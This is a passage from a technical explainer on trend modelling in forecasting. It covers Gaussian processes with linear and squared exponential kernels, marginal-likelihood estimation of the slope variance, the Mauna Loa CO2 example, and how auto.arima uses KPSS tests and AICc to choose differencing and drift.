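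Standardising the values without rescaling time is not enough, because the size of the slope still depends on the length of the series. A noise-free line through n observations one step apart has a squared slope of 12/(n² − 1) when its values are scaled to variance one. This is 0.5 for five observations but only 0.0005 for 155. A slope variance of 1 is therefore a reasonable size for the short series but about 2,000 times too large for the long one.

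### Very large variances and explicit mean functions

A forecaster with no view about the line can let both prior variances grow without limit. In the formulas for the coefficient route, the inverse of the prior covariance matrix, S⁻¹, then shrinks to zero, which leaves

mean = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

covariance = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

These are the least-squares coefficients and the usual formula for their sampling variance. The limit exists as long as the observations include at least two different times. In this limit the forecast doesn't depend on the position of time zero or the units, because the prior that depended on them no longer has any effect.

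The same limit links the linear kernel to another common way of including a trend, putting it in the mean function. *Mean functions for GPs*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, presents this as the way to model a trend. The mean-function approach has two versions, which treat uncertainty very differently.

In the simpler version, the mean function is a fixed line, which the forecaster subtracts before fitting and adds back afterwards. This leaves the predictive variance unchanged, which is correct only if the forecaster knew the line in advance. If the forecaster estimates the line from the same data and then treats it as fixed, the interval is too narrow. In the example, subtracting the least-squares line and counting only the noise would give an interval from 11.5 to 15.5 at time 5, compared with 9.7 to 17.3 when the line's uncertainty is included.

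The second version is O'Hagan's model, a line with unknown height and slope plus a Gaussian process with some other kernel. With finite prior variances, it is the same as adding a linear kernel to the other kernel. *Regression* also gives formulas that keep the line separate. Let C be the covariance matrix of everything except the line, so that C is the other kernel's matrix plus σ²I. If the prior on the coefficients has mean zero, their posterior mean is

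ŵ = (XᵀC⁻¹X + S⁻¹)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

and the forecast at time t\* is

x\*ᵀŵ + k\*ᵀC⁻¹(y − Xŵ)

where k\* contains the other kernel's covariances with time t\*. The first term extends the line. The second adds what the other kernel predicts from the departures of the data from that line. The variance also has two parts, the usual Gaussian process variance and an addition for uncertainty about the line.

When S⁻¹ is zero, the model is a Gaussian process around a line with completely unknown coefficients, and ŵ is the generalised least-squares estimate, which allows for correlated departures from the line. The choice between a linear kernel and a linear mean function with unknown coefficients therefore depends mostly on how much prior information to use.

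In numerical work, *Regression* warns against approximating the limit with huge variances in the linear kernel, because the entries of the covariance matrix grow without bound. The formulas above avoid this by using S⁻¹, and the book recommends them even for moderate variances.

The mean function can also include prior knowledge about the trend's direction. Suppose similar products have typically grown by 1 unit per step, so the forecaster gives this product's slope a prior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. The estimated slope in the example becomes (17 + 10)/20 = 1.35 instead of 0.85, because the prior now pulls it towards 1. A linear kernel alone cannot express this belief, since it always gives the slope a prior mean of zero.

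Duvenaud recommends estimating a constant level from the data instead of averaging over its possible values, as the example does by subtracting 5. Treating the estimated level as known does little harm, but treating an estimated slope as known is much riskier because the resulting forecast error grows with the horizon.

### Estimating the slope variance from one series

Most programs set the slope variance by maximising the marginal likelihood rather than by hand. The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian model choice* describes this method for linear regression.

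In the example, with the other variances fixed at 1, the slope variance affects the marginal likelihood only through the least-squares slope of 1.7. Before anyone sees the data, that estimate has mean zero and variance v_b + 0.1, made up of the prior variance of the true slope and the error variance of the estimate. The part of the log marginal likelihood that depends on v_b is therefore

−½ log(v_b + 0.1) − 1.7²/(2(v_b + 0.1))

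Widening the prior raises the second term, because a slope of 1.7 becomes less extreme relative to the prior, but it lowers the first. Their sum is highest when v_b + 0.1 equals 1.7², which gives a slope variance of 2.79.

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, illustrates the marginal likelihood by fitting the variance of a zero-mean normal distribution to n numbers. The best estimate of the variance is the average of the squared numbers. A single time series has only one slope, so n is 1 when fitting the slope's variance, however many observations the series contains. A longer series allows a more accurate estimate of that slope, but it doesn't show what other slopes might have occurred.

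The estimate is correspondingly imprecise. The data are about 220 times as probable with a slope variance of 2.79 as with 0.1, which rules out very small values, but only 3.6 times as probable as with 100. The usual likelihood-ratio rule gives a 95% range of about 0.33 to 360. With accurately measured slopes from 100 comparable series, the standard error of the estimated variance would be about 14% of its value, which is one reason to learn priors from many series.

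In Kitagawa's fits to the hardware series, the estimated slope variance was between 0.00045 and 0.00048 in every model with a linear kernel, whichever other kernels the model included. If 155 observations with variance one lay on a straight line, the square of its slope would be about 0.0005. The fitted variance is therefore close to the square of the one slope in the data, and gives little information about the slopes that similar series might have.

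This vagueness hardly affects the forecast in the example, where slope variances of 1, 2.79 and 100 give forecasts of 12.73, 13.21 and 13.49. It matters more when the trend is weaker. If z is the least-squares slope divided by its standard error, setting the slope variance by maximising the marginal likelihood multiplies the slope by 1 − 1/z². This reduces the slope by 3.5% in the example, where z is 5.4, and by 25% if z is 2. If z is 1 or less, the best slope variance is zero, so the forecast is flat and its interval includes no uncertainty about the slope, even though the data may be compatible with a moderate rise or fall. According to the University of Edinburgh, fitting a few such settings is less prone to overfitting than fitting all the coefficients, but overfitting is still possible. The full Bayesian alternative is to give the slope variance its own prior and average over it.

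The marginal likelihood also cannot compare a finite slope variance with an infinite one. Its logarithm contains the term −½ log v_b for large v_b, so it falls without limit as the prior widens, even though the forecast converges. For the infinite case, *Regression* gives a standard solution, which scores only the part of the data that a line cannot explain. In the example, this score is −5.26 and the score for the original settings is −8.55, but the two are not comparable because the first is a density for three numbers and the second for five. The modified score is still useful for choosing the length-scale of another kernel in a model that keeps the same unknown line.

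The noise variance is usually unknown too, and five observations give only a rough estimate of it. The squared residuals from the least-squares line sum to 1.1, so the estimated noise variance is 1.1/3 ≈ 0.37. Treating this estimate as exact would narrow the least-squares interval to 11.2 to 15.8. Gundersen instead gives the noise variance a prior and averages over it, which changes the forecast distribution from a normal to a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With the standard uninformative prior, the interval widens to 9.8 to 17.2. In this approach the prior variances of the coefficients are multiples of the noise variance, so the ridge penalty does not depend on the noise variance.

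### Why uncertainty grows away from the data

With very large prior variances, the least-squares line has two independent sources of error. One is its height at the average time t̄, which has variance σ²/n. The other is its slope, which has variance σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². At a distance d from the average time, an error in the slope shifts the line by d times that error, and so contributes d² times its variance. The variance of the line at time t\* is therefore

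σ²(1/n + (t\* − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

which is the formula in LSHTM's *Additional material*, from a regression course at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

In the example, the variance is 0.2 at time 0, 2.7 at time 5, 10.2 at time 10 and 40.2 at time 20. Once the slope error dominates, the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to distance, so the edges of the interval become nearly straight lines that spread apart. The shocks in a random walk with known drift add variance only in proportion to the horizon.

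More observations reduce both errors, but spreading them out helps only with the slope. *Prediction*, a chapter of an online regression textbook, describes widely spread data as an anchor for the line. If the five observations were two steps apart instead of one, the variance of the slope would fall to a quarter, and that of the line at a distance of 5 from the centre from 2.7 to about 0.83. However, the interval for a new observation has a minimum width. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains that more data can bring the uncertainty about the line close to zero but cannot remove the noise in the next observation.

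With finite prior variances, the variance of the line is still quadratic in time, but smaller. If the intercept, slope and noise variances are all 1 and the observations are at times −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance of the line is 1/6 + t²/11. If time zero is not in the middle of the observations, the intercept prior also shifts the time at which the variance is smallest. For times 1 to 5, the minimum is at 2.5 instead of 3, because the intercept prior acts like a sixth observation at time zero.

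All of these variances assume that the series follows a straight line. In an example from the University of Edinburgh, a straight line is fitted to points that clearly follow a curve. Twelve lines drawn from the posterior lie almost on top of each other, because the data leave little doubt about which straight line fits best. The interval is therefore narrow, even though all the lines in it are wrong.

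## Why forecasts need a trend term

When a series follows a curve, a straight-line model can make wrong predictions with too little uncertainty. The squared exponential kernel is more flexible and can fit almost any smooth curve through the data, but past the last observation its forecast soon returns to the prior mean, whichever way the series was heading.

### Forecasts that return to the mean

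Under the squared exponential kernel, the correlation between the function's values at two times depends only on how far apart the times are. It is 0.61 at one length-scale, 0.14 at two, 0.011 at three and 0.0003 at four. In the prediction formula, mean = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, only k\* depends on the forecast time. Its entries are the covariances between the function's value at that time and its values at the observed times. A few length-scales past the last observation, every entry is close to zero, so the forecast is close to the prior mean.

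The five-point series has the values 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 at times −2 to 2. Subtracting the average of 5, as before, and setting the length-scale, the kernel's variance s² and the noise variance to 1 gives −1.31, −0.66, 0.19, −0.12 and 2.03 for the column (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. Time 5 is three length-scales after the last observation, so that observation contributes only 2.03 × 0.011 ≈ 0.02, and the earlier ones contribute almost nothing. Adding back the 5 gives a forecast of 5.02, well below both the last observation of 9 and the linear kernel's forecast of 12.73.

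The fitted curve falls from 6.97 at time 2 to 6.22 at time 3 and 5.27 at time 4. The 95% interval for a new observation at time 5 runs from 2.3 to 7.8, which excludes even the latest value. After time 5 the interval stops widening, because the forecast variance cannot exceed the prior variance of 1 plus the noise variance of 1.

More accurate measurements would hardly improve the forecast. With no noise, the curve would pass through all five points, and the forecast for time 5 would still be only 5.07. The length-scale matters much more. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that a squared exponential kernel cannot extrapolate more than about one length-scale past the data. He also warns that the smallest wiggle in a series usually determines the fitted length-scale, so brief fluctuations can shorten the range of a forecast even when the longer movement is smooth.

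Returning to the mean is sensible for a stationary series such as the lynx numbers, because its long-run average is a reasonable forecast for the distant future. But if a series has a trend, its past average is usually a poor forecast of its future level.

Roberts, Osborne and colleagues (2012), in *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference*, model a few noisy points from a function that contains an exponential decay. A model with a flat prior mean and a squared exponential kernel fits the points well, but its long-term forecasts depend mostly on the flat mean. When they replace the flat mean with a decay curve of unknown size and speed, a few points are enough to estimate the curve, and the forecasts follow it.

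That remedy requires knowing the shape of the trend. Roberts and colleagues point out that when a straight-line drift has unknown size and direction, the prior mean stays at zero and the drift only adds variance. A linear kernel can represent such a drift.

### What adding the linear kernel does

Suppose that f(t) = g(t) + h(t), where g and h are independent Gaussian processes with mean zero. Here g is a straight line with a linear kernel, k_L, and h is a smooth curve with a squared exponential kernel, k_S. The covariance of f between two times is

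Cov(f(t), f(t')) = Cov(g(t), g(t')) + Cov(g(t), h(t')) + Cov(h(t), g(t')) + Cov(h(t), h(t'))

= k_L(t, t') + k_S(t, t')

The two middle terms are zero because g and h are independent. Sums of independent normal variables are normal, so f is also a Gaussian process. A mean and a kernel determine a Gaussian process completely, so any Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k_L + k_S has the same distribution as a random line plus an independent smooth curve. We can add more kernels in the same way, and Corani and colleagues build their automatic forecaster from a sum of five.

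In the example, adding a linear kernel with intercept and slope variances of 1 raises the forecast at time 5 from 5.02 to 12.00. The estimated slope is 1.39, compared with 1.55 from the linear kernel alone, because a temporary departure from the line accounts for part of the rise in the combined model. For the same reason, the slope is less certain than with the linear kernel alone. Its variance is 0.19 instead of 0.09, and the 95% interval for a new observation is 6.8–17.3 instead of 9.1–16.4.

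The marginal likelihood supports the trend term here. Its logarithm is −12.76 for the squared exponential kernel alone and −9.04 for the sum of that kernel and the linear kernel, so the observations are about 41 times as probable with the linear kernel included. The linear kernel alone does slightly better, at −8.55, because the five observations lie close to a line and give little reason to add a curve.

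### Extracting the trend component

A forecaster may want to see the trend separately, for example to report underlying growth. The observations are sums of the line, the curve and the noise, and the last two are independent of the line. The covariance between the line at time t\* and an observation at time t_i is therefore just k_L(t\*, t_i). Conditioning on the data in the usual way gives the posterior for the line:

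mean = k_L\*ᵀ(K_L + K_S + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k_L(t\*, t\*) − k_L\*ᵀ(K_L + K_S + σ²I)⁻¹k_L\*

Here K_L and K_S are the two kernels' matrices for the observation times, and k_L\* is the column of linear-kernel covariances between those times and t\*. Every component uses the inverse of the whole model's matrix, and only the covariances outside the inverse change. Replacing k_L with k_S there gives the smooth curve, and the two means add up to the full prediction. Duvenaud gives the same formulas for any number of kernels.

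The latest observation in the example is 4 above the average. In the model, the line accounts for about 2.8 of this, the curve for 0.5 and noise for 0.7. At time 5, the line contributes 7.00 and the curve 0.01, so the forecast comes almost entirely from the trend.

At time 2, the variance of the line is 1.15 and that of the curve is 0.81, but the variance of their sum is only 0.67. The observations measure the sum, so they leave more doubt about how it divides into line and curve than about the sum itself. If the line is higher than estimated there, the curve is probably lower, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.67. In a plot, the error band of the trend can therefore be surprisingly wide compared with that of the overall fit.

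### How a long length-scale imitates a trend

A squared exponential kernel with a long enough length-scale can produce a reasonable trend forecast without any help. To see why, multiply out the square in its exponent:

s² exp(−(t − t')²/2ℓ²) = exp(−t²/2ℓ²) × exp(−t'²/2ℓ²) × s² exp(tt'/ℓ²)

The last factor can be expanded as

s²(1 + tt'/ℓ² + (tt')²/2ℓ⁴ + ...)

The first two terms of the expansion are a linear kernel with intercept variance s² and slope variance s²/ℓ². The later terms add curvature, which is slight while t and t' are small compared with ℓ. The factors in front multiply every function by the bell-shaped curve exp(−t²/2ℓ²). So a function drawn from the process is a random line plus some curvature, scaled down towards zero far from time zero. The kernel is stationary, so placing time zero in the middle of the data does not change the forecast.

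If ℓ is 10 and s² is 100, the implied slope variance is 1, as in the linear kernel. The table shows forecasts for the five-point series with these settings and those from the other models, all with a noise variance of 1.

| Time | Squared exponential, ℓ = 1, s² = 1 | Squared exponential, ℓ = 10, s² = 100 | Linear | Linear + squared exponential, ℓ = 1, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.22 | 9.58 | 9.64 | 9.59 |
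| 5 | 5.02 | 12.20 | 12.73 | 12.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 15.39 | 20.45 | 18.95 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 10.12 | 35.91 | 32.85 |
| 30 | 5.00 | 5.70 | 51.36 | 46.75 |

The long length-scale delays the forecast's return to the mean of 5 but does not prevent it. Up to time 5 the forecast is nearly as good as one from an explicit line, but it levels off at about 15.4 shortly after time 10, roughly one length-scale past the data, and has nearly returned to the mean by time 30.

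A squared exponential kernel can imitate a linear trend well, even beyond the training data. *PyData Berlin 2019*, a notebook on forecasting with scikit-learn, uses a series of 1,000 artificial points that combines a regular wave, noise with standard deviation 0.3 and a line that rises by 0.01 per step. The model has a periodic kernel for the wave and a squared exponential kernel for the trend, but no linear kernel. After training on the first 700 points, its mean absolute error on the last 300 was 0.274. The noise alone would produce an error of about 0.24, so the model followed the trend closely while the line rose by another 3 units.

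The program started its search for the length-scale at 100, with an upper limit of 1,000. It must have settled well above 100, because the last test point is 300 steps past the training data, and with a length-scale of 100 the forecast there would have fallen back towards the mean. A long length-scale was easy to find because the trend was exactly straight and the training stretch was long. With a short or irregular series, the marginal likelihood may lead to a much shorter one.

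### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

The best-known real example is the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which rises steadily and has a yearly cycle. Rasmussen and Williams modelled it in their textbook with a sum of kernels, none of them linear. scikit-learn's *Forecasting of CO2 level on Mona Loa dataset using Gaussian process regression* follows their approach, using monthly averages from 1958 to 2001. A squared exponential kernel represents the long-term rise, and three other parts represent the yearly cycle, smaller irregularities and noise.

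The fitted trend kernel has a length-scale of 51.6 years and a standard deviation of 44.8 parts per million (ppm). By the expansion above, this kernel is similar to a linear kernel whose slope has a prior standard deviation of 44.8/51.6, or about 0.87 ppm per year. The concentration rose from about 316 ppm in March 1958 to 400 ppm in May 2013, an average of 1.5 ppm per year, which the implied prior allows for.

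scikit-learn says that its model deliberately does not force the trend to increase. With this length-scale, the correlation between the trend's values is 0.98 over ten years, 0.63 over fifty and 0.15 over a hundred. A forecast for the next few years can therefore continue the rise, but a forecast for 2150 would be close to the average for 1958–2001. No one would choose that as a prediction about the atmosphere. It follows from the kernel.

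The imitation can also fall short much sooner. Engels and Fonnesbeck (2022), in *Gaussian Process for CO2 at Mauna Loa*, fitted a similar model, with a trend length-scale of about 50 years, to the data up to the end of 2003 and used it to forecast when the concentration would first reach 400 ppm. The upper edge of the forecast band, two standard deviations above the mean, reached that level in May 2015, two years after the measurements did in May 2013.

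Engels and Fonnesbeck partly blame the zero prior mean, which pulls the forecast down away from the data. They also suggest that the concentration may be rising faster than a straight line, and note that using a single best estimate for each hyperparameter understates the uncertainty. Their test does not separate these explanations. A linear kernel would reduce the pull towards the mean, but a straight line would still forecast too low if the rise were speeding up.

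Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, used a program to choose the kernel for the Mauna Loa data. It began with single kernels, then repeatedly tried adding or multiplying in another, keeping the candidate with the best score at each stage. The score was an approximation to the marginal likelihood that penalizes extra hyperparameters. The program first chose a rational quadratic kernel, which is equivalent to a mixture of squared exponential kernels with different length-scales. This kernel fitted the observations smoothly but extrapolated poorly. The extrapolation improved when the program added a periodic kernel, and again at the next stage.

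After a search ten stages deep, the final model included a linear kernel, multiplied by a squared exponential one, in its long-term trend. Its other components were a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, so the program divided the data in broadly the same way as Rasmussen and Williams. For annual solar irradiance from 1610 to 2011, the same search produced a model with only periodic and squared exponential kernels. An automatic search can therefore leave out a linear kernel that does not improve the score.

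### Kitagawa's comparison of kernels

In an experiment published in September 2026, Kitagawa tested every combination of the linear, squared exponential and periodic kernels on the hardware series. The table gives the summed log-likelihoods for the 70 training observations and the 85 test observations.

| Kernels | Training score | Test score | Squared exponential length-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
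| Linear + squared exponential + periodic | 44.4 | 72.6 | 7.8 |
| Squared exponential + periodic | 30.5 | 66.8 | 16.6 |
| Linear + periodic | 14.4 | 20.0 | – |
| Linear + squared exponential | 13.9 | −24.9 | 1.9 |
| Squared exponential | −2.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | −1.0 | −7.5 | – |
| Periodic | −101.0 | −119.0 | – |

The full model has the best score on both data sets. Removing the linear kernel lowers the test-set score by only 5.8, or about 0.07 per observation, so the average held-out value is about 7% less probable. Removing either of the other kernels lowers the score far more.

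The loss is so small because the squared exponential part compensates for the missing linear kernel. Its fitted length-scale more than doubles, from 7.8 to 16.6, and its variance rises from 0.023 to 0.726. One smooth curve then contains both the long-term trend and the shorter-term variation around it. Kitagawa notes that this kind of compensation mixes different sources of variation and makes the components harder to interpret.

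The squared exponential kernel can do this only because the periodic kernel accounts for the seasons. On its own, it must also follow the seasonal swings, so its length-scale drops to 0.5, which is an example of the problem Duvenaud warns about. If both models were extended past the end of the data, the one with a length-scale of 0.5 would return to the mean about 35 times sooner than the one with a length-scale of 16.6.

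The test only involved filling gaps within each series. Kitagawa always kept the first and last observations for training, divided the time between them into 68 roughly equal parts and picked one training observation at random from each, so no gap between training points is longer than about four observations. A squared exponential kernel can easily fill gaps this short, whether or not the series has a trend.

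The 5.8-point difference therefore measures the linear kernel's value for interpolation only. To measure its value for forecasting, one would train the models on the first part of the series and score them on the rest. The model without a linear kernel has a length-scale of 16.6, so it might still forecast well over a short horizon, but its forecasts would eventually turn back towards the mean.

Better training scores also do not guarantee better predictions. In the same report, Kitagawa fitted several kernels to yearly sunspot numbers, and the squared exponential kernel used alone had the worst training score but the best test score. For the hardware data, the two scores agree about the full model, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

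### Multiplying by a linear kernel

Kernels can be multiplied as well as added. If g is a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k, the function t × g(t) has covariance tt'k(t, t'). Multiplying a kernel by the linear kernel tt' therefore scales the amplitude of its functions in proportion to distance from time zero.

Multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one gives a seasonal pattern whose swings grow steadily. A December peak that adds 2 units at time 10 will add 4 at time 20. Many sales and traffic series behave roughly like this, because a busier market has bigger seasonal peaks. Adding the two kernels instead would raise the level of the series over time but leave the swings the same size.

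The best-known example is the monthly number of international airline passengers. For these data, the search by Duvenaud and colleagues produced a kernel that can be written as a sum of three products:

- Squared exponential × linear gives a smooth and nearly straight trend.
- Squared exponential × linear × periodic gives a yearly cycle whose swings grow roughly in proportion to time.
- Squared exponential × linear × rational quadratic gives short-term deviations, which also grow.

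If time zero is set to the middle of the data, which is convenient for a straight-line trend, a kernel of the form tt'k(t, t') makes the seasonal swings shrink to zero halfway through the series and then grow again with their signs reversed. Including the intercept variance avoids this, because the product (v_a + v_b tt')k(t, t') describes one seasonal pattern of constant size plus t times a second, independent pattern. Another option is to model the logarithm of the series, as Kitagawa did. Swings that are a constant percentage of the level then have a constant size, so a sum of kernels is enough.

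Multiplying a linear kernel by a squared exponential one gives a line whose height and slope vary smoothly over time. Forecasts then return to the prior mean again, because the squared exponential factor makes the covariance shrink towards zero with distance. With all variances and the length-scale equal to 1, the covariance between the values at times 2 and 5 is 11 under the linear kernel and 0.12 under the product. The prior variance at time 5 is 26 under both. A forecast from the product at that distance is therefore close to the prior mean, with a very wide interval.

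The trend in the Mauna Loa model from the automatic search is of this type, so it will eventually return to the mean, at a distance set by the fitted length-scale. To make the line continue at every horizon, a forecaster has to add the linear kernel as a separate term.

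## How automatic ARIMA procedures handle trend

A forecaster who adds a linear kernel decides in advance to allow a slope in the forecast. Automatic ARIMA programs make that decision separately for each series. They first choose how many times to difference the series, then whether to include a constant in the model of the differenced series. The long-run forecast depends on both choices.

The best-known procedure is the algorithm that Rob Hyndman and Yeasmin Khandakar published in 2008. It is available as the function auto.arima in the forecast package for R, a statistical programming language. Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026), in *MetaARIMA*, still call it the state of the art for configuring ARIMA models, and *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes a version built into BigQuery, Google's database service. The algorithm has four steps:

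1. Decide whether to take a seasonal difference.
2. Apply a statistical test, the KPSS test, repeatedly to choose d, the number of first differences.
3. Search for good values of p and q.
4. During that search, decide whether to keep a constant.

### Seasonal differencing

A seasonal difference subtracts the value from one full season earlier, so for monthly data it is y_t − y_{t−12}. Labels for seasonal models have a second bracket, (P, D, Q), for terms at lags of whole seasons. D is the number of seasonal differences, which auto.arima limits to one by default.

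To choose D, the program splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and calculates

seasonal strength = 1 − Var(remainder)/Var(seasonal pattern + remainder)

If the remainder has variance 1 and its sum with the seasonal pattern has variance 4, the seasonal strength is 0.75. The program takes a seasonal difference if the strength exceeds 0.64. Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild report in *Number of differences required for a stationary series* that this threshold gave the most accurate auto.arima forecasts on data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, which had 3,003 and 100,000 series.

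Seasonal differencing also removes a straight-line trend. If a monthly series rises by 2 a month, each value is about 24 higher than the value a year before, so the seasonal differences scatter around 24. Such a series usually needs no first difference. But the program must keep a constant in the model, or its long-run forecast will repeat the same yearly pattern without rising.

### The KPSS test

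Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published the KPSS test in 1992. It treats a series as the sum of a fixed level, a random walk and stationary noise. The null hypothesis is that the random walk has zero variance, so that the series is stationary around its level. The program differences the series only if the test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level. The older Dickey–Fuller test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series contains a random walk, so it leads to more differencing when the evidence is weak.

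To calculate the statistic, subtract the mean from the n observations to get the deviations e₁, ..., e_n. Then form the running totals S_t = e₁ + ... + e_t. The statistic is

KPSS = (S₁² + S₂² + ... + S_n²)/(n²λ²)

The running totals of deviations from the mean stay small if the series stays near a fixed level, because the deviations keep cancelling. They grow when the series wanders or climbs, since it then spends long stretches on one side of its mean. The 5% critical value is 0.463.

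The divisor λ² is the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between neighbouring deviations:

λ² = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(L + 1))γ_j, summed over j = 1, ..., L

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance, and γ_j is the sum of products of deviations j steps apart, divided by n. Without this allowance, a stationary series with slow swings would often fail the test. The R code sets L to 3√n/13 rounded down, which is 0 for up to 18 observations and 2 for 100.

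In the five-point series, the deviations from the mean of 5 are −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4. The running totals are −3, −5, −5, −4 and 0, and their squares add up to 75. The variance is 6 and L is 0, so the statistic is 75/(25 × 6) = 0.50. This is just above 0.463, so the program takes a first difference.

The program then tests the changes, which are 1, 2, 1 and 3. The test statistic is 0.22, well below the critical value, so the program stops with d = 1. If the changes had also failed the test, it would have taken a second difference and stopped there, because the default maximum is two.

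### Why a series around a sloping line fails the test

A second version of the KPSS test subtracts a fitted straight line instead of the mean, to test for stationarity around a trend. Its 5% critical value is 0.146. The function that determines how many differences to take offers both versions, and the level version is the default in the code from Hyndman and colleagues. *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*, Hyndman's source code for auto.arima as of March 2026, calls that function without specifying a version, so the level version applies unless the user changes it.

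Whether the five-point series is differenced depends on the version of the test. The deviations from the least-squares line are 0.4, −0.3, 0, −0.7 and 0.6, which give a statistic of 0.098, so the trend version would leave the series undifferenced.

For points exactly on a sloping line, the default statistic does not depend on the slope. With L = 0 it equals (n² + 1)/10n, which is 0.52 for five points. For 100 points, where L is 2, it is about 3.4, more than seven times the critical value. Noise lowers the statistic, but in a series of 100 observations, a trend that accounts for about 3% of the variance brings the average statistic up to the critical value. The program therefore differences most long series that have a visible slope.

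A series with a trend is not stationary around a level, and the default test in an automatic ARIMA procedure correctly detects this. The trend may be deterministic, a fixed line from which the series departs only temporarily, or stochastic, an accumulation of shocks that each shift the level permanently. The test cannot distinguish between the two, and the program differences the series in either case. Makridakis and Hibon, in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, blame this practice for the poor accuracy of ARIMA forecasts.

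Users can select the trend version of the test in auto.arima, but that alone does not produce a sloping forecast. If the test indicates that no differencing is needed, auto.arima fits only models with a constant mean, and the long-run forecast for the five-point series is about 5.

To fit a line, the user must supply time as an explanatory variable. The program then fits the line by least squares and applies the KPSS test to the residuals. If the test still indicates one difference, the code cancels it, because the first difference of time is a constant and would drop out of the model. For the five-point series, the result with p = q = 0 is the least-squares line, which gives 13.50 at time 5.

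### The search for p and q

Once d and D are fixed, the program compares models by the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = −2 log L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here L is the maximised likelihood, k is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance, and n is the number of observations left after differencing. Lower values are better. The second and third terms penalise extra parameters, and the third matters mainly for short series. The criterion cannot be used to choose d, because differencing changes the data, and the likelihood of five observations is not comparable with the likelihood of their four changes.

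For a non-seasonal series, the search starts with ARIMA(2, d, 2), ARIMA(0, d, 0), ARIMA(1, d, 0) and ARIMA(0, d, 1). All four include a constant if the amount of differencing permits one, and the program also tries ARIMA(0, d, 0) without a constant. Starting from the best of these, the program changes p or q by one, then both together, and tries adding or removing the constant. It moves to a better model as soon as it finds one. The search ends when no neighbouring model improves the score, or after 94 models.

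This shortcut can miss the best model. Hyndman designed the defaults for forecasting many series quickly, and recommends a full search to anyone who has only one series and can wait.

Several defaults have changed since 2008, according to the current source code and CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2*, the change log on R's package archive.

| Step | 2008 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing D | Canova–Hansen test of whether the seasonal pattern is stable | Seasonal strength above 0.64 (since 8.3) |
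| Series of two seasons or fewer | No special rule | No seasonal difference (since 8.16) |
| Comparing models | AIC, which lacks the third term above | AICc (since 3.17) |
| Largest p and q | 5 | 5, or a third of the series length if that is less (since 3.17) |
| Models near the limit of stationarity | Rejected if a root is below 1.001 | Rejected if a root is below 1.01 |

The last row concerns models that behave almost like a random walk. When p = 1, the root is one over the autoregressive coefficient, and the program now rejects coefficients above about 0.99, compared with 0.999 in 2008. The choice of d has changed least. The program still chooses it with repeated KPSS tests at the 5% level, and the change log lists no recent change to those defaults.

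Choosing the orders from a short series reduces accuracy. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) simulated series from known ARIMA models and compared the automatic procedure with an "oracle" that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients. With 24 observations, automatic selection raised the error by 9.9% to 13.9% in three scenarios. The oracle also beat TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, in 15 of 16 scenarios. Most of the automatic method's weakness on short series therefore comes from selecting the model. The comparison does not separate mistakes in d from mistakes in p and q.

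Cerqueira and colleagues choose ARIMA configurations using results from other series instead of the tests and the AICc. They evaluated many configurations on the M4 series and trained a model to predict which would be among the most accurate for a series, given features such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. For a new series, their program picks a varied shortlist, scores it on small parts of the data and repeatedly discards the worse half. Their method was more accurate than the automatic procedure on the M1, M3 and Tourism collections. The configurations include d and D, so past forecasting accuracy guides the amount of differencing, but they do not include the constant, which determines whether a once-differenced model's forecast slopes.

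### When the program keeps a constant

The total number of differences, d + D, determines which constant auto.arima considers. With no differences, the constant is the mean of the series, and with one, it is the drift. With two, auto.arima allows no constant because it would make the forecast a quadratic curve (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models*).

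The procedure chooses whether to include drift as part of its AICc search. In the simplest case, it compares a random walk with and without drift. For a long series, it keeps the drift if the average change is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, a threshold that about 16% of random walks with no true drift would pass by chance. The usual 5% test is stricter, requiring about 2 standard errors.

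The program can also leave out real drift. Suppose a random walk has 115 monthly observations and a drift of 0.1 standard deviations of its monthly shocks. The program would keep the drift in only about 36% of such series. Over 18 months the error is modest, because the missing drift adds up to 1.8 times the standard deviation of a single shock, while the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks is 4.2 times that of a single shock. The error matters more at longer horizons, because drift accumulates in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the accumulated shocks grows only in proportion to the square root of time.

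A Gaussian process with a linear kernel handles a weak trend more gradually than the AICc rule does. If the marginal likelihood sets the slope variance, a slope two standard errors from zero shrinks by 25%, and a slope 1.2 standard errors from zero shrinks by about 69%. The AICc rule keeps the whole average change in the first case and drops it in the second, so a single new observation can switch an ARIMA forecast from flat to sloping.

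The five-point series is too short for AICc to work well. The random walk has an AIC of 18.6 without drift and 13.9 with it, so selecting by plain AIC would keep the drift. But with only four changes, the small-sample correction adds 2 to the first score and 12 to the second, so the model without drift has the lower AICc, 20.6 against 25.9. For a model with p = q = 1 and drift, the denominator of the correction is −1, so the correction subtracts 40 from the score instead of adding to it. The forecasts below therefore show how particular models compare, not which one auto.arima would select.

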